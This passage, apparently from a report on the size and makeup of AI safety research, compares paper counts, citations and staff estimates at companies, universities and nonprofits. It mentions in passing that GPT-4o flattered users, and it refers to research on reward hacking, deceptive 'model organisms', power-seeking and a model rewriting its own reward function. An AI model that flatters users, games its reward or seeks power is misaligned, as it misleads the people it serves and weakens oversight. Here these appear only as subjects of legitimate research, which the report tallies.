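The Tracker excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where its creators say a large part of safety research appears. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and their papers usually face lighter review. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its 2026 conference. People starting out in research often publish in workshops. The results MATS lists for its summer 2024 programme include a study of manipulation and deception by language models, which NeurIPS workshops accepted, and contributions to a paper on AI safety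 via debate, which won a best-paper award at ICML. The debate paper qualifies for the Tracker, but the workshop version of the manipulation study does not.

These omissions probably lower the measured shares of companies and nonprofits. Academics need papers at selective venues to advance their careers, while companies can publish on their own websites and small nonprofits may prefer a quick blog post to months of peer review. The creators describe the data as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research and caution against treating it as a survey of the whole field.

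The Tracker also seems to leave out papers from NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets, the natural place for a new test of dangerous capabilities. *Whose Safety?* lists 12,319 papers for the three conferences in 2025, and its NeurIPS figure is almost identical to the official number for the main track alone. The Tracker's total for that year is slightly lower. Its count of capability evaluations may be low partly for this reason.

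*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers a wider set of 102,329 papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, including workshop papers in the published proceedings. Like the Tracker, it leaves out preprints. The Tracker's website has an experimental trend line for arXiv preprints, and its creators suggest a fuller analysis as future work.

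The data on organisations are also incomplete, because the program checked only the list of known names, the affiliations on a paper's first page and the first part of its acknowledgments. The creators estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the proportion of linked papers in 2026 from 16% to perhaps 17%, far too little to explain the fall from a third.

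The choice of names matters more, and it is an old problem. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* was built mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles, so a researcher with no ties to those organisations was less likely to appear in it. The Tracker started from complete lists of accepted papers, which avoids the problem for the papers themselves but not for its data on who produced them.

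The published totals stop at ICML 2026, so they leave out NeurIPS 2026. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a September 24 deadline for decisions, and NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the conference for December 6–13 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. The accepted papers are now known, and MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, lists 94 of its own in the main track. If NeurIPS accepted about as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them concern safety, it would add roughly 440 safety papers and bring the 2026 total to about 1,440, nearly twice the figure for 2025.

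## Five companies against six universities: papers and citations

The Tracker counts conference papers from a few AI companies but gives no total for universities. Strauss and colleagues compared the two sectors. They collected research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and worked out how much of it concerns safety, who wrote it and how often other researchers cite it.

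The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Google DeepMind" here covers all of Google's papers. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025, so they don't reflect the latest growth in safety research that the Tracker shows.

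### How they built the collection

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" (the design behind most current language models) and "foundation model". They found 9,439 papers with an author at one of the eleven institutions. The search leaves out much of the older work on image classifiers that ETO counts.

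Because OpenAlex barely covers OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers added research from the two companies' websites, partly by reusing a list that Delaney and colleagues had compiled. They included research blog posts but left out system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish when they release it. A blog post from Anthropic could therefore count as a paper, while one from a university laboratory usually could not. They did not collect papers from Meta's website.

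To find the safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first kept those that used at least one of 23 words or phrases, including "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "control", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to read the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers, and it rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. They name three different OpenAI models for this step in different parts of the paper, and they report no check of the labels against human judgement.

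The model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring a model's abilities, flaws and risks |
| Alignment | Making models behave as people intend, including work on deception |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their answers |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, misuse and leaks of personal data |
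| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of particular groups |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from systems that act on their own or with one another |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company rules |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products in use, such as addiction or persuasion |

Most of the categories cover much more than catastrophic risk. In a peer-reviewed version published in 2026, Strauss and colleagues kept both totals but described the 1,178 more accurately as "risk and reliability" papers.

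### The split

Companies wrote about a third of the safety papers, or slightly more under fractional counting. By either count, their share is higher than their share of all generative AI papers.

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, before adjustment | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| All generative AI papers, before adjustment | 6,899 | 2,540 | 27% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | 438 | 255 | 37% |
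| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

After the adjustment, safety makes up 12% of the universities' papers and almost 17% of the companies', which Strauss and colleagues give as 16%. Their paper also lists fractional totals of 3,140 for universities and 1,272 for companies under the label "All Generative AI", but these leave out the safety papers. Adding the 438 and 255 safety papers gives the totals in the table above. Mistakenly dividing by the smaller totals would give 14% and 20%.

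The companies' share rises under fractional counting because they write more of their papers in-house. On average, companies keep two-thirds of the credit for a safety paper and universities keep 55%, with the rest going to co-authors elsewhere. Together, the eleven institutions have 693 papers' worth of credit out of 1,178 papers. If none of the 1,178 is a duplicate, the five companies have about 22% of the credit, the six universities have 37%, and authors at other universities, other companies, nonprofits and governments have 41%.

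The companies' 37% is therefore their share of the output of eleven chosen institutions, and it depends largely on which institutions were chosen. Tsinghua University has nearly as many safety articles as Carnegie Mellon in ETO's count but isn't included here. Adding six more universities with the same output as the first six would cut the companies' share from 37% to 23%, while adding Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba would raise it. The study leaves out nonprofits and governments, so it can't show how safety research divides among the four sectors.

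Google also accounts for most of the companies' papers, with 969 of the 1,527. Without Google, the companies' share of generative AI papers would fall from 30% to 14%. Meta's total of 64 looks too low. In ETO's count, Meta has a third as many safety articles as Google, but here it has a fifteenth as many generative AI papers.

A company can also publish less without doing less research. Google DeepMind published markedly fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the laboratory was holding back research to protect its competitive position, and add that it had taken on responsibility for Gemini, Google's main AI product.

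### Papers that companies and universities write together

A study of joint papers, *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024), gives some idea of how much the choice of counting rule matters. Yamauchi and Katsurai examined 20,549 papers published from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large conferences that cover all of AI. Databases often omit affiliations for these conferences, so they extracted them from the papers.

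They found 1,919 papers, or 9%, with authors from both a company and academia. Another 18,353 had no company author, which leaves at most 277 that companies wrote alone. At these conferences, then, at least 87% of the papers with a company author also had an academic one.

Since 2012, about 80% of the joint papers have had an academic first author, who in AI usually does most of the writing. Companies would get credit for up to 2,196 papers, or 11% of the total, under full counting, but about 660, or 3%, under lead attribution. The remaining papers are not all from universities, because Yamauchi and Katsurai also count nonprofits, hospitals and government bodies as academic.

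They then trained a program to tell from the abstract whether a paper was joint or had no company author. With equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, only a little better than guessing. A stronger program might find more differences, but the result suggests that joint papers deal with much the same subjects as papers from academia alone. Joint papers credited to a company are therefore weak evidence of its own priorities.

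Strauss and colleagues were surprised to find few papers written jointly by the five companies and six universities they studied. Their result may differ from that of the AAAI and IJCAI study partly because the two studies cover different institutions. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers at those conferences are Chinese. Neither conference specialises in safety, and company laboratories that publish safety research on their own websites may collaborate less. But the eleven institutions' share of the credit shows that their safety papers also have many outside authors.

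### Citations

The universities publish more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but the companies have 60% of the citations. The figures below cover all generative AI papers, with both papers and citations divided by authorship.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
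| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| UC Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| MIT | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **All six universities** | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

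Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Among safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind publishes more safety papers than all six.

Strauss and colleagues used a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, controlling for its category. The chance was below about 2% for university papers and up to about 9% for company papers, so working on popular topics does not fully explain the companies' lead.

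Citations measure how much other researchers use or mention a paper, which has little to do with how much work went into it. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contains only an earlier version with none recorded. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters, to about 30,700, although the amount of research it did would be the same. Many of the paper's citations probably come from people who use the method to build chatbots and have no particular interest in safety.

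Companies also have advantages in attracting citations. Researchers who test a well-known model usually cite the paper that introduced it. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later apply and refine, so the better-known paper may not be the more original one. The figures are good evidence that a few companies shape what other researchers read and build on, but they can't show which sector does more safety research.

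### Research on high-stakes uses

Strauss and colleagues put most emphasis on how little both companies and universities publish about the effects of AI products on people once the products are in use. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Universities do much more research on ethics and bias.

To measure this gap, they searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas. They needed a separate search because they had assigned each paper only one category and had put several studies of sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) under alignment. The last column below seems to give the share of matching papers that also count as safety research.

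| Area | Examples of keywords | University papers | Company papers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce | marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
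| Disclosure | audits, model cards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Some papers match more than one area. Counting each paper once, universities have 217 papers, or 6% of their generative AI research, and companies have 67, or 4% of theirs. None deals with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. But the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the team behind the study, uses it to make the much stronger claim that 96% of the companies' safety output deals only with pre-release concerns. If all 67 company papers were safety research, they would make up 26% of the companies' 255 safety papers. Applying the percentages in the last column to both groups gives a rougher but more realistic estimate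 of this share, about 12% for companies and 19% for universities.

The difference between the two groups comes from medicine, misinformation and finance, which account for 4.0% of university papers and 1.7% of company papers. Some of the universities have medical schools and all have business schools, which may explain part of the difference. The other five areas together account for slightly more of the companies' papers (2.9%) than of the universities' (2.2%), mainly because the companies study accuracy more.

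The keywords are also crude. A paper on diagnosing patients counts only if its title or abstract uses one of a few words such as "hospital" or "clinician". A paper that trains a model to read financial news counts even if it doesn't mention harm, which is probably why so little of the finance group is safety research. A test for hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) counts as research on deployment even if the developer ran it before release. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models examine the testing papers more closely, they estimated that 15–35% dealt substantively with products in use.

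Even if the counts were two or three times too low, there would still be few papers on some of these subjects. In more than five years of research at eleven leading institutions, only 22 papers deal with sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour. Another four discuss moderation and filtering, and two of those are about Google's advertising.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic future events. They argue that this focus leads companies to treat the model as the source of danger, and therefore to study it in isolation and neglect the product around it. They trace the ideology to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and say it later spread to universities through centres such as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

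This explanation can't be tested with their data, because a list of papers shows what researchers studied but not why. Some of their examples also count against it. They cite work from the Stanford institute on legal software that invents false information, which is the sort of research they want more of. They also praise Anthropic's studies of sycophancy and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task), although alignment researchers study both partly because they worry about more capable systems. People who define safety narrowly would also consider a focus on alignment sensible.

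The commercial explanation is also disputed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it agreed with almost everything they said. OpenAI later admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". The AI Disclosures Project treats this as typical of companies racing for customers, but also reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that OpenAI made an honest technical mistake. Both could be true, since a company in a hurry is more likely to make mistakes.

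Strauss and colleagues also point to the detailed records that companies keep of how people use a model. These can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so the risk of lawsuits gives companies a reason to withhold them. Universities can publish freely but have little access to the records.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access in tiers. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The companies would get some legal protection in return. This could help whichever explanation is right, because universities could study products in use without waiting for companies to publish.

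## What three leading companies publish, by type of safety research

Before Strauss and colleagues compared the two sectors, Delaney and colleagues sorted company research into finer categories to see which types might depend on outside money. Using their narrow definition, they collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 80 by their corrected count.

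They regarded these three as the leading developers of advanced AI, partly because the three had carried out the largest publicly known training runs. By some measures, Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would also have qualified. Papers from Google Brain, another Google AI group, count only from April 2023, when it merged with DeepMind.

### How they chose and labelled the papers

Delaney and colleagues went through each company's website by hand. They also searched arXiv, an online archive of preprints, for papers whose titles contained certain safety terms and whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They read the titles and abstracts, and the full paper when in doubt, and kept the papers that met their definition.

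The definition includes research on making a model forget how to design a biological weapon but excludes research on making it forget personal data, because that work mainly protects privacy. The search misses much of the work that company researchers do with outside collaborators, because it counts a paper with an outside first author only if the company's website links to it.

The researchers drew up 11 categories from published research agendas and conversations with experts, and gave each paper the single label that fitted best. They had a language model check the labels and changed some as a result. As in the Tracker, a paper that fits two categories counts in only one. Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, which concerns both power-seeking and model organisms. Moving one such paper from power-seeking to model organisms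 would leave two papers in each.

| Type of research | What it involves | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Making better use of people's judgements in training, including where people struggle to judge a model's work | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people can follow | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
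| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or a tendency to do harm | 7 | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Finding out whether models try to gain resources or influence, and preventing it | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safe by construction, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 | 2 |
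| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Giving a model a bad trait on purpose in order to study it | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **61** | **80** |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback accounts for 39%, more than in the wider field. Its nearest equivalents in the Tracker, alignment training and scalable oversight, together make up 27% of safety papers at the three conferences. Interpretability has a slightly smaller share of the company papers than of the Tracker's (24% against 28%), and robustness has about the same share of both. Safety evaluations make up 11% of the company papers, while dangerous capability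 evaluations make up only 2% of the Tracker's, although the Tracker probably misses some.

### From 61 papers to 80

The first version of the study, from September 2024, had 61 papers. The corrected version has 80 for the same companies and the same 31 months, so the first count was nearly a quarter too low by the researchers' later standard.

The correction did not change the order of the two largest categories. Human feedback remained first, rising from 34% to 39% of the papers, and interpretability remained second, falling from 28% to 24%. The small categories were less stable. Before the correction, unlearning was one of three approaches on which the companies had apparently published nothing. Afterward it had two papers, as many as safety by design.

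The corrected collection still has gaps. Stein-Perlman (2024) introduced the study, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the data missed about half of the team's output, listing three papers and two blog posts. He added two more papers that would count if interpretability were defined as broadly as human feedback, a category that in his view covered almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training.

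Delaney replied that neither search had picked up these items, and that adding them now would treat the companies inconsistently. Adding all seven would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total, compared with 36% for human feedback. Conmy also thought DeepMind's blog posts were comparable to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which Delaney and colleagues had included because Anthropic called them a paper on its website. Delaney and colleagues preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

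Even a complete collection would be too small to support conclusions about rare subjects. Multi-agent safety makes up 1.9% of the Tracker's safety papers, and control makes up 0.4%. If companies chose subjects in the same proportions as everyone else, a random set of 80 papers would include none on multi-agent safety about one time in five, and none on control nearly three times in four. The two zeros in the table could therefore occur even if companies give these subjects as much attention as other researchers do.

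### What companies gain from each type

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each type of work, published or not. They considered three incentives. A reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, and an accident could destroy that reputation. Some research helps a company comply with regulation, or prepare for rules it expects. Other research makes the company's products more useful.

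Training a chatbot on human feedback, in the form of people's ratings, benefits a company in three ways. It makes the chatbot less likely to insult users, which protects the company's reputation. It also makes the chatbot less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. The largest benefit is that the chatbot becomes more useful. Without this training, a model tends to continue whatever text it receives instead of trying to do what the user wants. Companies can apply the simpler forms of this training immediately.

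The three companies published 31 papers on human feedback and three on power-seeking, the possibility that an advanced system might gather money, access or influence because these would help it achieve almost any goal. Companies have much less incentive to study power-seeking. Most of the danger lies with future systems, so a company earns little credit for working on it now. Regulators can't easily ban power-seeking, because much of it is legal and ordinary, although liability for serious accidents might encourage some caution. Prevention could also make a product less useful. A system that manages a supply chain has to plan several steps ahead and keep pursuing its objective, and both behaviors worry safety researchers.

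Delaney and colleagues judged the incentives themselves, without an independent measure, and some categories fit the scheme badly. Customers hardly notice interpretability research, and its commercial benefits are indirect. Regulation could push companies either way. Understanding its models well will help a company comply with a rule that decisions must be explainable, but its progress might also encourage governments to introduce such a rule. Interpretability is nevertheless the second-largest category. Delaney and colleagues suggest Anthropic's values and history as one explanation, since Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version. They had left values out of the analysis because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice between types of research, but in a study of three companies, one company's preferences can determine the size of a whole category.

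A large category can also contain neglected work. The human feedback category includes debate, in which two copies of an AI system criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges the result. It also includes iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train a new system to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an older one, and then repeat the process. Researchers designed both for systems whose work people can't evaluate without help, so they do little for current products. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on techniques that bring benefits sooner.

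Outsiders cannot always leave a subject to companies, even when companies have a strong incentive to study it. Companies want safety evaluations to reassure customers and satisfy regulators, which gives them a motive to design tests that are easy to pass. Outside firms that depend on the companies for work may have the same motive. Delaney and colleagues therefore think it might be worthwhile for governments and philanthropists to support work on evaluations, however much of it companies do.

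### The approaches companies are expected to leave alone

Delaney and colleagues identified three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

Research on model organisms could embarrass the company that does it, because news that the company deliberately built a deceptive model may alarm people who don't understand the purpose. The results could also strengthen the case for regulation, and a company that has shown how its products might fail may be more exposed to negligence claims if they do. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post objected that the effect on the case for regulation depends on the findings, because difficulty in producing a misaligned model would suggest that regulation is less necessary. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic's researchers, who had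 pioneered this approach, might continue with it whatever the incentives.

When several companies' systems interact and cause harm, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, it is hard to tell whose product was at fault. This weakens the effect of both reputation and regulation on multi-agent safety. Companies do have a growing commercial reason to work on the subject, because they increasingly sell systems that act on their own and will meet other such systems. The count of zero also understates the companies' work. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Papers from this work fell outside the collection because, for example, the first author was from elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

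Safety by design would mean moving from deep learning, the method behind nearly all current advanced systems, to methods that let developers prove their systems are safe. No well-researched alternative exists, and the first provably safe systems might be less capable than ordinary ones. Companies that expect to keep improving their products by scaling up existing methods have little reason to work on this.

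Delaney and colleagues expected company research to grow somewhat in four other small categories: power-seeking, honest AI, unlearning and control. Another question under Stein-Perlman's post was why control, which had no papers, wasn't among the neglected approaches. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that control doesn't conflict with companies' interests, so companies would probably take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. The list of neglected approaches depends more on judgements about incentives than on the number of papers. For example, unlearning and safety by design have two papers each, but only the latter is on the list. Delaney and colleagues made these predictions in 2024, and more recent counts give some indication of whether they held.

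### Company posts and papers up to the end of 2025

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, studied the same three companies but measured the share of each one's published research that concerns safety. He collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's website (2016 to 2025) and 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025). For DeepMind, he collected 233 papers from the company's publication index, which begins in 2023.

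He gave only the titles to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a trend line for each company. Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic surprised him most, and he concluded that the company's reputation for safety comes mainly from what it published around 2023.

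The trends are less reliable than they look because the items differ so much. DeepMind's index lists research papers written for specialists, while a post on a company's website may present a major study or a minor one, and the company chooses what to feature. The collection averages 78 papers a year from DeepMind, 17 posts from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, and these figures reflect publishing habits far more than the amount of research. With six posts a year, labelling one more as safety research raises OpenAI's share for that year by about 17 percentage points.

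Finke acknowledged most of this. He thought the unequal units were the biggest fault in the analysis and that OpenAI set a higher bar for its posts than Anthropic did. In the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, he added that the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. He also thought safety research at Anthropic might have kept pace while other parts of the company, such as the team behind its programming tool Claude Code, began to publish more.

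A reader of the forum version also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. Leaving out those posts would lower Anthropic's measured share, and could produce a false decline if the company had moved more of its safety writing there over time. OpenAI opened its own alignment blog in December 2025, so any later count that searches only its main website will have the same problem.

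Another reader argued that no count of publications can answer the question, because companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 projects to improve its models, and publishes 15 of the first and 10 of the second. Safety would make up 60% of its publications but only 20% of its research. DeepMind's figure also has an error in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes safety's share look smaller. Finke's results are some evidence of what each company chooses to publish, but weak evidence of how it divides its researchers' time.

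### The Future of Life Institute's list

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of his own analysis. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades companies on their safety practices. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including a count of technical safety research.

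The count started as a list Stein-Perlman compiled for his website AI Lab Watch. It includes work "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse", such as interpretability, scalable oversight, unlearning, model organisms and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out research on capabilities, papers on hallucinations and the reports companies issue with new models. His list ran to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to 31 May 2026 and added companies he hadn't covered.

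| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied produced 114 of the 127 items, or 90%, so limiting the study to them left out little of the narrowly defined research that AI developers publish. The table gives totals by year, not by type of research, so it can't be used to update their breakdown. But the institute links to the full list, which anyone could sort into the same 11 categories.

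Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety's share of its posts fell. Its other output probably grew faster, as Finke suspected. At DeepMind, the number of safety publications fell slightly each year to 2025, although Finke found that safety's share rose a little. Small changes in the table may mean nothing, especially after July 2025, when different people began deciding what belonged on the list.

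The institute's totals look more like a selection of company-led work than a full record. The Tracker lists DeepMind researchers on 107 safety papers at three conferences alone, and OpenAI researchers on 74. DeepMind's 40 items on the institute's list are close to the 42 conference papers that the Tracker lists as led by DeepMind. Anthropic's two totals are similar, at 46 on the institute's list and 51 in the Tracker, probably because it relies less on conferences.

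The three leading companies' output on this list has also grown much more slowly than the field. It rose about 70%, from 22 items in 2023 to 38 in 2025, while the number of safety papers at the Tracker's conferences rose more than sevenfold. If the list's standard stayed the same, the leading companies' share of published safety research has fallen sharply. That would fit the view of AI control researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote under Stein-Perlman's post in 2024 that research outside the companies looked competitive with theirs in total and had probably produced more progress. He also thought counting papers was a poor way to settle the matter.

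Another of the institute's indicators covers help for outside researchers, which a count of company papers largely leaves out. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all supply mentors to MATS, and Anthropic runs a funded, supervised four-month fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000, but reserve deeper access mainly for organisations that test models before release. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no papers on the list, but they contribute something to safety research by releasing models that anyone can download and examine, which outside researchers need for work such as interpretability.

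The institute asked seven experts to review its evidence. For "existential safety", the part of the index that includes the research count, they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. They ranked the top three higher only for their research records and support for outside researchers, since they found no explicit safety strategy at any of them. One reviewer rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Interpretability could still prevent harm if a company withheld a model after finding signs of deception in it, but a list of papers doesn't record such release decisions.

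The institute also asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked on its safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, which has no papers on the list, gave a figure. It reported "10+" for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products, such as preventing users from getting round safeguards.

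## Counting the people: about 1,100 in 2025

Only Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a figure for its safety staff, so any count of the people in the field relies mostly on outside estimates. Stephen McAleese has made two. In 2022 he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the figures at about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total. Technical research means experiments and theory about AI systems themselves, while non-technical work covers policy, governance, forecasting and campaigning.

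### How he estimated each organisation

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. For each one he checked the team page, LinkedIn, the organisation's publications and the people associated with it. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large companies he also looked at research agendas, and he tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

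The figures look like guesses, too. Of the 66 active organisations in his technical table, 30 have an FTE count that is a multiple of five, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Errors of a few people matter little in a total of 600 but can matter for a single organisation. The first edition listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, which removed 20 FTEs, more than the 15 he gives OpenAI.

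His table now adds up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without the 25 at three groups that closed in 2024.

### Who employs the technical researchers

McAleese sorted the organisations by subject, so the table below regroups the active ones by sector. It counts firms that sell products or have commercial investors as companies, groups led by a professor or based at a university as universities, and other private organisations as nonprofits.

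| Sector | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Members with ten or more FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 33 | 259 | 43% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20, Apollo Research 19, Constellation 18, FAR 15, Transluce 15, Redwood Research 10, London Initiative for AI Safety 10, LawZero 10 |
| Companies | 15 | 163 | 27% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, Goodfire 29, OpenAI 15, Conjecture 10 |
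| Universities | 16 | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15, David Bau's group 12, and four with 10 each |
| Governments | 2 | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

Of the 33 nonprofits, 23 have fewer than ten staff. METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete, has the most. The other government body is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with one FTE. It mainly funds research done elsewhere, so a staff count reflects little of its contribution.

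Some of these assignments are doubtful. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, does some of its work with AI developers. The OECD would call it a company if most of its income came from selling that work. ACS, a group of five that studies how AI systems and people interact, is based at Charles University in Prague and could be counted with the universities. Moving both would leave nonprofits with 39%, companies with 30% and universities with 23%. The list may also count some people twice. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, has a university group of nine and also leads Transluce.

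A larger question is how many of the nonprofits' staff do research. MATS trains researchers, Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley that houses other groups, and the London Initiative for AI Safety provides offices and training. Together the three have 48 FTEs, most of whom would not count as researchers under the OECD's rules. Without these three organisations, nonprofits have 38% of the total, still the largest share.

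### Whether the list undercounts companies

The nonprofits' lead depends on the figures for a few companies. McAleese estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 85 FTEs together, but readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought this was too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while McAleese's figure was 30. McAleese accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies. He added that a company could have many staff who sometimes work on safety, and that together they might add a good deal to its safety work.

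Companies would need 96 more FTEs, an increase of 59%, to match nonprofits. A count made half a year later suggests that they may well have them. The count comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the leading developers how many people worked on safety. When they declined to say, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

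Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. It counted 119 of them at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. These results appear in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column.

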